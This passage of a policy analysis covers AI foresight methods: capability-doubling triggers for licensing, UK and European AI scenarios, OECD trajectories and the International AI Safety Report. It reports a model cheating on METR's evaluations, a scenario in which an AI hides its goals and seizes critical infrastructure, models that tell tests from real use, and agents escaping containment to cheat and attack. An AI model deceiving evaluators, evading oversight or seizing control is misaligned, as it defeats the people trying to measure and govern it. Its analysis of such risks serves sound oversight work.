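The Dutch experience therefore supports scheduled reviews more clearly than triggers. The second review led the programme to change course, but the review took three years, and the measures it recommends will face the same funding and delivery problems. A country can tolerate some of this delay when the sea rises by millimetres a year.

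### A trigger for an indicator that doubles

Some measures of AI capability multiply instead of rising steadily. If an indicator doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^((L+R)/d) while the government waits for a review and then acts, with *L* and *R* now in months. To finish in time, the government needs

trigger = danger level × 2^(−(L+R)/d)

The best-known indicator of this kind is the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate, measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Using METR's figures, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts it at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every 3.1 months.

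METR has since measured newer models on a harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that this update gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, and says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's first dataset showed a slower trend, with a doubling around every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026).

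The table shows where the trigger belongs, as a fraction of the danger level, if action takes 12 months.

| Doubling time | Period or date of the figure | Continuous watch | Quarterly review | Yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to 2025 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/11 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 | 1/10 | 1/18 | 1/100 |
| 3.1 months | March 2024 to February 2026 | 1/15 | 1/30 | 1/225 |

Suppose a government decides that a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, would be dangerous without licensing. At the November rate, the trigger must be about 20 hours if the government reviews yearly and about 111 hours if it reviews quarterly. If the frontier is now at 40 hours, a government that reviews yearly should already have started, while one that reviews quarterly has about five months before the frontier reaches its trigger.

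Even with continuous monitoring, the trigger has to be set at a tenth of the danger level, because the action itself takes a year. Shortening the action by a month helps exactly as much as shortening the interval between reviews by a month. Dutch works in the main water system ran three years late, and a delay that long would allow ten doublings, or growth by a factor of about a thousand.

The doubling time is also an assumption and needs its own signpost. A government that wrote its plan in early 2025 would have used a doubling time of seven months, which, with yearly reviews, puts the trigger at 1/11 of the danger level. At the present rate, the indicator climbs from there to the danger level in about a year, but the plan needs two years. The rate could rise again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment which found that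 capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Halving the doubling time squares the fraction, so a trigger at 1/100 of the danger level would have to move to 1/10,000.

Forecasting a date instead would not avoid the problem. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. An adaptive plan can respond to such a surprise in the year it happens, if someone is watching the indicator and has the authority to act on it.

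### What the indicator measures

The time horizon covers one kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and results that a program cannot score. METR (2026) adds that the time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work independently.

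The latest round also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as those based on real work. If a similar ratio held at the danger level, a score of 2,000 hours would correspond to real tasks of about 60 hours.

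Whether a 50% success rate is too low a bar depends on the harm. An employer could not hand over a job to a system that fails half the time, but a criminal who can retry an attack needs only one success, so the same score might understate the danger of misuse.

The measurements themselves are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, growth from the low end to the high end would take about 13 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different treatments of the human completion times, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would change the warning time by about four months, and a change of up to 10% in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the yearly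 trigger between 1/67 and 1/170.

The estimated doubling time also depends on where the trend starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The British figures start at 4 minutes, so almost three of their seven and a half doublings fall within that easier range. This is a reason to prefer the 3.6-month figure for planning, and to distrust any single doubling time.

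### Who controls the gauge

AI systems and their developers can affect the measurements on which a trigger depends, a problem that does not arise when a tide gauge measures the sea. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the evaluators left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. In the licensing example, the first figure would not reach even the 20-hour trigger, and only the third would reach the 111-hour one. A plan therefore has to set the scoring rule before anyone knows what result it will produce.

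Developers also control much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Anthropic may have had good commercial and safety reasons, but a government relying on such a report would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing most of the evidence behind it. Developers also have a reason to keep their scores low if crossing a trigger brings costly rules, and their own safety thresholds create the same problem.

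A government can reduce these risks by giving its own evaluators access and by using several signposts that are hard to manipulate all at once, such as test results, reported incidents and the share of real research work that AI completes. It could treat an unreliable measurement as a reason for an unscheduled review, so that a developer gains nothing from spoiling the test.

### False alarms and late alarms

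An early trigger gives more time to act but produces more false alarms. If the trigger were set at 1/100 of the danger level, a government would begin licensing two years before the expected danger. In that time the trend might flatten, or researchers might find that a time horizon of 2,000 hours does little harm. The country would then have paid for rules it did not need, and ministers might hesitate at the next alarm. A late trigger leaves the country unprotected while the indicator keeps doubling. Where to set the trigger depends on how the harm of acting unnecessarily compares with the harm of acting too late, and people will disagree about both.

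Splitting the response into stages makes the choice easier. Suppose nine of the twelve months go on drafting rules and training inspectors, and the last three on bringing licensing into force. With quarterly reviews and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the government would start preparing at 1/18 of the danger level, or about 111 hours. It would start bringing licensing into force only at about 1/3, or roughly 630 hours. If the trend stopped between those two points, the government would have done some unnecessary drafting and training, but no developer would have needed a licence.

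## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 and their revision

A government that prepares licensing in stages can set triggers only for harms that somebody has thought of, and scenarios help people think of more. Britain's Government Office for Science has published two sets of AI scenarios, both ending in 2030. It built the first in 2023 for the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, and replaced it in June 2026. The second set shows how quickly assumptions about AI can become outdated, even when many experts helped choose them.

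### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science published the first set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in April 2025, although the document is dated January 2024. The Office consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. Through desk research and workshops, it listed 27 open questions, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves and how much conflict the world would see. It then grouped these into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

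The team described two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties, which gives 32 possible combinations. For capability, one extreme was systems that answer requests under human oversight, and the other was an early form of AGI that sets its own goals.

The team reduced these with morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many factors that are hard to quantify. Analysts consider the outcomes two at a time and reject pairs that could not sensibly occur together. Five uncertainties give 40 pairs to check. Rejecting one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, which saves a lot of work but means that one mistaken rejection rules out a quarter of the possible futures.

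Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to identify the five that were diverse and interesting enough to use, rather than the five most likely. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology companies automate jobs and the public turns against them. "AI Wild West" has many moderately capable systems, some of them built for crime. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a very general system spreads through the economy although nobody can test it in all its uses. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers release powerful agents that cause accidents and help attackers.

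The Office deliberately left out any largely favourable future. Most of its experts believed a good outcome would need new UK policies, and the Office had kept those out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own.

### What 32 members of the public thought

The research company Thinks then discussed the scenarios with 32 people in three places. The participants were chosen for their varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, and each attended two workshops. At the first, held in person, they considered how much safety, capability, breadth of use, and constraints such as regulation mattered to them. They then discussed the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each scenario and revisited their priorities. At the second, held online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of their views and discussed who should do what.

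Participants agreed that AI should be useful, but never at the expense of safety, and they expected government and regulators to ensure this. They preferred the AI Disappoints scenario, where the main risk they saw was wasted money. One said that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They disagreed about whether the scenario was realistic.

They found Unpredictable Advanced AI largely plausible, and they feared accidents and terrorism more than they valued the medical advances it offered. Job losses seemed inevitable to them, and they wanted companies to use some of their profits to help pay for retraining. AI Wild West made them feel powerless, and their main worry was large-scale fraud. Knife's Edge may have frightened them most, though they disagreed about how plausible it was.

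The 32 participants were too few to represent the country, and they were reacting to scenarios that the Government Office for Science had designed to be difficult, as facilitators reminded them throughout. However, they had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the design does not fully explain their caution. The experts the Office consulted wanted a much larger public deliberation to follow. For the 2026 revision, the Office reports workshops with officials and outside experts, but no new ones with the public.

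### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science revised the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. They kept the five uncertainties, with small adjustments, and added a sixth by separating labour displacement from adoption, so how widely people use AI in a scenario no longer determines how many jobs it displaces. They rewrote all the evidence and redefined the scales, on which 1 and 5 mark the limits of what they consider plausible in 2030. Even a score of 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

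The new scenarios follow three paths of AI progress. Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, organisations restrict what AI may do, and job losses stay within certain occupations. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, which spreads the economic gains but also helps criminals.

In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, progress continues until AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, the new and more favourable scenario, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, companies replace their staff with AI, unemployment reaches the level of a recession, and much of the profit goes to two American developers.

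Take-Off is the only scenario on the third path. In this scenario, AI speeds up its own development, and from 2029 it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training and controls critical systems.

The table gives each scenario's 2023 score followed by its 2026 score.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Labour displacement (new) |
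|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | none | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 |

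Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5, 5, 1, 2 and 1, became part of Take-Off. An annex comparing the two sets gives Slow Burn's access score as 2, but the scenario has a 3.

### Which assumptions had aged

The team changed some scores to correct the earlier reasoning. For example, it raised the adoption score in the job-loss scenario from 3 to 5 because AI could hardly displace so many workers unless most firms used it. The team lowered the safety score in Take-Off from 4 to 1 mainly because it had merged two scenarios.

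Other changes respond to events. The largest raises the minimum AI progress by 2030 that experts considered plausible. In the 2023 scenario AI Disappoints, the systems of 2030 still struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close supervision. In Slow Burn, which has the same capability score, they write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. Real models had passed the level in AI Disappoints by 2026, so the scenario that participants liked most was the first to become implausible.

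AI Disappoints also included an "AI bust" in 2025, in which investors fled and start-ups failed, but the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 team had also expected slow progress to leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. By 2026, developers were releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, about three months after closed models of equal capability. The expectation that a few companies would stay at the frontier has been more accurate, and it is among the main findings of both sets of scenarios.

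Take-Off also combines high use with low safety, which no 2023 scenario did. The experts had thought unsafe AI fitted best with low use, because people and businesses would not trust it. In Take-Off, people use a dangerous system widely because it hides its faults and rival states are in a hurry.

### Taking one policy through the set

The Office suggests several exercises. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, or test a plan against a sudden shock. They can also stress-test a policy against each scenario by asking what would help or hinder the policy, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what the government should do differently now.

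Under the earlier licensing policy, developers report on their frontier models, and licensing starts after three serious incidents in a quarter. In Slow Burn, defences mostly keep up with attackers, so licensing might never start and the policy would cost little. But licensing frontier models would do little about much of the harm in this scenario, including fake media that undermine elections and many young people's dependence on AI companions.

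In the Open Frontier scenario, serious incidents are common and licensing starts early. But licensing achieves little, because anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, and Western rules have little influence on the leading Chinese developers. Officials might respond by adding duties for British companies that use the models and spending more on cyber defence.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, there are only two important companies to license, so licensing would be simple to administer. But Britain depends on both, so refusing a licence could hurt Britain more than the company. Their systems are also mostly safe, and the main damage is unemployment, which incident reports would not record.

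The policy fails most dangerously in Take-Off. The leading system conceals its aims, so incidents look isolated and repairs appear to work. Even if developers reported everything they knew, the number of reported incidents might stay below three a quarter while the system gained control of critical infrastructure. Britain also receives the newest systems several months after the American government does. To learn of the danger in time, Britain would have to negotiate early access for its own evaluators well before 2029. The same agreement would give it some protection in Transformation Economy, which is a good reason to begin negotiating now.

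The Office calls measures that help in every scenario "low regret", although it has not calculated regret for any policy. Its 2023 examples were wider AI skills, less biased models and stronger international cooperation.

### How the health department used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the scenarios, but it documents only one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios and extended each further into the future. Officials examined the effects on health services, social care, patients, staff and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and complete,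 sorted the answers by theme and revised the scenarios.

The case study explains this procedure but does not mention any health policy that changed because of it. It is good evidence that a department can adapt the scenarios to its own work, but it is still unknown whether they lead to better decisions.

### Leaving out the government's response

The Office leaves UK policy out of its scenarios, which gives every proposal the same starting point. This omission also makes the scenarios unlikely, and in 2023 the Office itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. A minister can use the unemployment in the Transformation Economy scenario to compare policies, but should not read it as a forecast.

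The rule that the scenarios should contain no policy is also difficult to keep. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the European Union and the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain has therefore helped to make policy in this scenario, and officials cannot test the effect of such standards by adding them, because they are already there.

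### Capable AI that few people use

The Office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. It admits that law, culture or slow-moving organisations could prevent this. In 2026 only about one in four UK firms used AI, and within those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

None of the new scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. Every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores 4 or 5 for adoption. The 2023 set included one such combination, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but it disappeared in the merger. A labour ministry testing a retraining fund against the new scenarios would therefore find none in which AI can do most office jobs but employers hold back from using it.

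The merger also removed the combination of very capable AI and open access. In the new set, no scenario with a capability score above 1 has an access score above 3. The Office reasons that faster progress would require money and computing power that only the largest companies have. But if open-weight models stayed three months behind while progress continued, criminals would have nearly the best AI in the world by 2030. The set needs a scenario for this, especially since the licensing policy would probably fail in it.

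### A European set with branching stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built its own scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 using a similar method. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that could change important decisions and did not depend heavily on one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. Staff discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results with 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry.

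The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges five scenarios by the pace of progress and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control development. The pace is fast if AI automates AI research and gradual if progress levels off. Each scenario follows one story for a few years and then splits into two endings.

In "Plateau", developers run short of good data, and AI settles into narrower uses. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate the market. In "Diplomacy", governments cooperate because of dangerous incidents, which leads either to global licensing or to an unstable pause. "Arms Race" ends in war between the great powers or in a long, tense rivalry. "Take-off" ends either with humans losing control of AI or with several countries developing it in parallel. The second ending covers fast progress with many developers, which the British scenarios do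 not.

The branches make it easier to choose signposts. In Plateau, events depend on the result of a huge training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investment collapses and people gradually learn to use the AI they have. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases an open model of similar ability, and hackers strip out its safeguards. An official would therefore know to watch the results of the largest training runs and how long open models take to catch up. The British scenarios focus on conditions in 2030 and give less detail about how the world gets there.

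Governments also act in the Centre's scenarios. In one ending of Big AI, the European Union enforces its technology laws more strictly, and American companies suspend their services there. Including government actions makes the scenarios less suitable for comparing policies cleanly, but it helps officials think about how others might respond. A British team could use the Big AI ending to examine what happens if the UK refuses a licence to one of two companies it depends on.

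The Centre dropped job losses from its nine factors because it thought they would largely follow from how autonomous AI becomes, whereas the British team made them a separate uncertainty. As a result, the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have equally capable AI but very different labour markets. This approach is more useful to a ministry deciding how to support workers.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

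Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. The Government Office for Science treats such estimates as outside the scope of its work. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided not to, because it wanted readers to take every possibility seriously and discuss the decisions that lead to each.

Another, more technical reason is that the British scenarios overlap, can turn into one another and do not cover every future, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. A scenario that specifies six outcomes is also less likely than any one of those outcomes, although the detail can make it more convincing.

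Judgements of likelihood still affect which scenarios are used. The British team rejected 19 of its 32 original combinations, mostly because they seemed implausible or incoherent. In 2026 it reported that it expects a few companies to continue dominating frontier AI, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario. The health department left out both slow scenarios. The Centre discarded futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think the discarded futures unlikely. A reader who took the remaining scenarios as a representative sample would overestimate the danger of open models.

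Officials also need some idea of how likely each scenario is when they decide how to spend money. A stress test can show that a hospital plan fails in the Take-Off scenario, but not how much is worth spending to protect the plan.

A reasonable compromise is to assign probabilities only to the three paths of progress, which are mutually exclusive, and not to the full stories. For the fastest path, the forecasts of Erdil, Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts suggest a range from well below 20% to above 50%. A department could then check whether its decision changes within that range, as in the licensing example.

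### The June set in December 2026

In the slowest of the UK government's scenarios, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. In METR's November results, models could already complete tasks of about that length with a 50% success rate. AI in this scenario is also still poor at producing new insights, which is hard to square with its success on a Millennium-class problem but more consistent with the models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR.

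The Centre's Plateau scenario has become outdated faster, because it describes progress as largely stalled by late 2026, whereas METR has found that progress sped up.

Todd found that the economy has changed much less than the technology. Companies may need more time to reorganise, in which case the faster scenarios could still prove accurate. If they continue to hold back, Britain will have very capable AI with modest economic effects, a combination missing from the June scenarios.

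The Office has not set a date for the next revision or specified what finding would prompt one. It leaves departments to choose their own signposts. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists this among six recommended actions, with teams asking what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching. The Office could also choose signposts for revising the scenarios themselves, for instance by reviewing them whenever real systems reach the level that the slowest scenario projects for 2030. AI systems may already have reached that level on software tasks.

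## Scanning for early signs of change: the OECD and the International AI Safety Report

Horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change, helps scenario teams find factors they didn't know about and can give a government new signposts to watch. Two international efforts do this for advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed experts in 2023 and published four trajectories of AI progress in 2026. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks every year, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

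### How a scan works

Health services scan for new medicines and devices so that they can prepare before these reach the market. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a British centre does this. The team sets the scope, then searches news, patents, funding calls, trial registries and journals, because early signs often appear outside the scientific literature. Unlike a systematic review, which starts from a defined topic, a scan looks beyond what the team already knows, so it gathers a lot of irrelevant material. The team filters this, judges how important the remaining items are, and reports them to people who can respond, such as research funders and professional bodies. In AI policy, the recipient might be a regulator with the power to order a test.

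A weak signal is an early sign of something that would matter if it continued. At first it can look like noise, such as an odd test result that nobody can repeat. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 items are real signals, and a filter keeps nine of them along with 5% of the other 990, or about 50 items. Only about 15% of the items it keeps are real signals. A second, independent check of equal accuracy would keep about eight of the nine signals and two or three of the 50 false ones, raising the share to about 77%. Ten newspapers repeating one press release would not provide such a check, because their reports are not independent. Scanners can also ask whether a plausible cause would make the sign grow, and whether a cheap test could settle the matter.

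Schmidt and colleagues built two tools to speed up the work. One runs many news searches at once and ranks an article higher if it appears near the top of the results and several searches find it. The other needs an analyst to mark at least three relevant documents, then moves similar ones up the list. In tests, the second tool could in theory save analysts about 65% of their reading while finding 95% of the relevant documents. But analysts can't know how many relevant documents are left, so they need an algorithm to decide when to stop, and adding one reduced the saving to 20%.

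Both tools favour documents that resemble what the team already had in mind. A report of an entirely new kind of AI failure would match few searches and few examples, so it could end up at the bottom of the list. The team could reduce this risk by also reading a random sample of the low-ranked documents.

### The OECD's 131 possibilities

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures and OECD staff began by compiling 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions. According to the OECD's summary of a September 2023 meeting, members gave each item two scores from 0 to 10. "Importance" combined the size of a possible impact with its probability. "Actionability" measured how much a group of like-minded governments could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years if they had the political will. Staff also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item.

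The OECD labelled items that scored high on both importance and actionability "policy opportunities", and important items that governments would find hard to influence "heightened attention needed". Several experts warned that readers might mistake low actionability for low priority. Staff then sketched desirable and undesirable futures using only items in the top 20% for importance and the top half for actionability. This carried a similar risk because it left out the important problems that governments have least idea how to solve, and planners may need scenarios most for those.

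The OECD's *AI's potential futures* sets out the ten risks, ten benefits and ten policy actions that the organisation later published as priorities. The risks are cyberattacks, disinformation, competitive races, AI with misaligned objectives, concentrated power, failures in critical systems, surveillance, governments that cannot keep up, opaque systems and greater inequality. The benefits include faster science, economic growth and better healthcare, and the policy actions include liability rules, bans on some uses and funding for safety research. The list has no survey scores, so readers cannot see how far apart the items scored or where the experts disagreed.

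The OECD describes all ten risks as already present, so the list mainly ranks known problems. This makes it more useful for deciding what to work on than as an early warning. Some of the experts thought survey respondents gave higher scores to things they already understood, such as AI safety, and that this might explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. They also pointed out that the survey paid little attention to the speed of change.

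### Four trajectories to 2030

In 2025, the expert group turned to the speed of AI progress and planned a detailed study of how AI capabilities might develop (OECD, 2025). The resulting paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), combines horizon scanning, trend analysis, a study of what drives progress, and interviews with nine experts. It uses evidence up to October 2025 and gives no probabilities.

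Each of the four trajectories has a historical parallel. In "Progress Stalls", AI levels off near its 2025 abilities, much as passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960. "Progress Slows" resembles the discovery of antibiotics, which became harder once researchers had found the easy ones. "Progress Continues" resembles the steady improvement of computer chips, and "Progress Accelerates" resembles DNA sequencing, whose costs fell faster and faster. Most of the interviewed experts expected something between "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", but all thought a wide range was plausible.

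Hobbs and colleagues scored each trajectory on nine OECD indicators so that people can later check which trajectory the world is following. The indicators compare AI with human abilities on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The Stalls trajectory has the same scores the OECD gave the best AI systems of late 2024.

| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
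| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If evaluators scored problem solving at 4 in 2028, for example, progress would already have exceeded the 2030 level in Slows. Language and social interaction have the same scores in Slows and Continues, so evaluators could not use them to tell those two scenarios apart. The paper also describes eight variants in which abilities develop unevenly. In "Digital-Only AI", problem solving reaches 4 while both physical indicators stay at 2. A labour ministry that saw this pattern would worry about office workers before warehouse workers.

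The scale is coarse, and the OECD still treats the indicators as a trial version. They also lag behind the technology. The first scores, published in mid-2025, described the AI of late 2024.

### Checking the trajectories against 2026

Hobbs and colleagues also projected the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, which can be checked sooner. They started from METR's data, in which the best AI managed tasks of 137 minutes and the length doubled every seven months. In Stalls, the length doubles only once more, to a little over 4 hours. In Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and the length reaches 2 days by mid-2030. In Continues, the doubling time stays constant, and the length reaches 24 days. In Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the length passes a month. These are 24-hour days, so 2 days is more than an ordinary working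 week.

METR's estimate had reached about 12 hours in February 2026, when the OECD published the paper. The low end of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was already above the plateau in the Stalls scenario. By November, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, close to what Slows projects for mid-2030. The Accelerates curve, which starts at 137 minutes in mid-2025, reaches only about 13 hours by November 2026, roughly a third of the real figure.

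METR had changed its set of tasks by then. Software is also only one kind of work, so the slower trajectories could still prove right about robots or social skills. For software, though, the scan missed how fast AI was improving. The faster growth was probably already visible in the data. The British government's figures put the task length at about 4 minutes in March 2024, and a rise to 137 minutes by mid-2025 implies a doubling roughly every three months. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but the gap between them is large. The seven-month figure was an average going back to 2019, so it hid the recent acceleration.

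Hobbs and colleagues called the 10% speed-up with each doubling in their fastest curve, the Accelerates scenario, relatively arbitrary. They calculated that a 30% speed-up would bring the scenario forward to 2027 and a 3% speed-up would delay it to 2034, but an official who read only the main projections would have missed these caveats.

### A yearly report and its updates

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, leads its team of more than 30 writers. Specialists review the early drafts. The national nominees, companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior researchers then comment on a full draft. The writers decide what goes in, and they make no policy recommendations.

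The first edition came out in January 2025, but a yearly report soon proved too slow. New training methods had enabled AI systems to reason step by step, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio is scientific adviser, says significant changes can now happen within months or even weeks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced the first of the shorter "Key Updates", which appeared on 15 October 2025 and covered capabilities and what they mean for risks. A second, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, it found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, though it was uncertain how well these worked.

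The first update came nine months after the first edition. At the pace METR measured between March 2024 and February 2026, task lengths grow more than sevenfold in nine months. The updates shorten the wait for new evidence, but a government that relied only on them would still need to set its triggers very early.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, narrows its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a new United Nations scientific panel covers broader concerns. It also adds the OECD's trajectories and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

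This edition warned early that models were more often telling tests apart from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described agents from leading companies that had recently escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks. METR had a milder form of the problem when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests, which left METR without a reliable score. The February warning did not mention escapes or attacks by agents acting alone, but it would have given any government that took it seriously a reason to fund tests that are harder to cheat.

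Seven of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper also worked on the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio as chair and the other six as senior advisers. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Sharing experts saves effort and helps the groups use terms consistently. But the three groups could also overlook the same thing, so a government should not treat their agreement as three separate confirmations.

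### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Those who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but society may suffer serious harm while they wait for conclusive evidence. The UN panel described the same problem in July 2026, warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

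A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a risk is real, *c* the cost of a measure against it, and *H* the harm if nobody acts. Suppose that acting now would prevent all the harm, while waiting would reveal whether the risk is real but leave time to prevent only a share *f* of it. Acting now costs *c*. The expected cost of waiting is

p × (c + (1 − f) × H)

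If the measure costs 10, the harm is 40 and the probability is one half, waiting has a lower expected cost only if late action can still prevent more than three quarters of the harm. If it can prevent only half, waiting has an expected cost of 15, so the government should act now. At a probability of 20%, waiting never costs more than acting, even if late action prevents none of the harm. These figures leave out the difficulty of repealing a bad rule, which would raise the cost of acting early.

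Good horizon scanning can uncover evidence earlier, which leaves more time to act and so raises *f*, making it safer to wait. But a poor scan can do harm if officials assume it would already have found any danger.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* suggests matching the response to the evidence for each risk. Documented harms such as fraud justify immediate safeguards, while less certain ones call for monitoring and measures that take effect at a set threshold. This approach is sensible for harms that would build up gradually. But if a risk might first appear as a catastrophe, there may be no earlier harm to document, and governments would have to base decisions on indirect signs, such as AI systems cheating in tests.

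### Whether foresight changes policy

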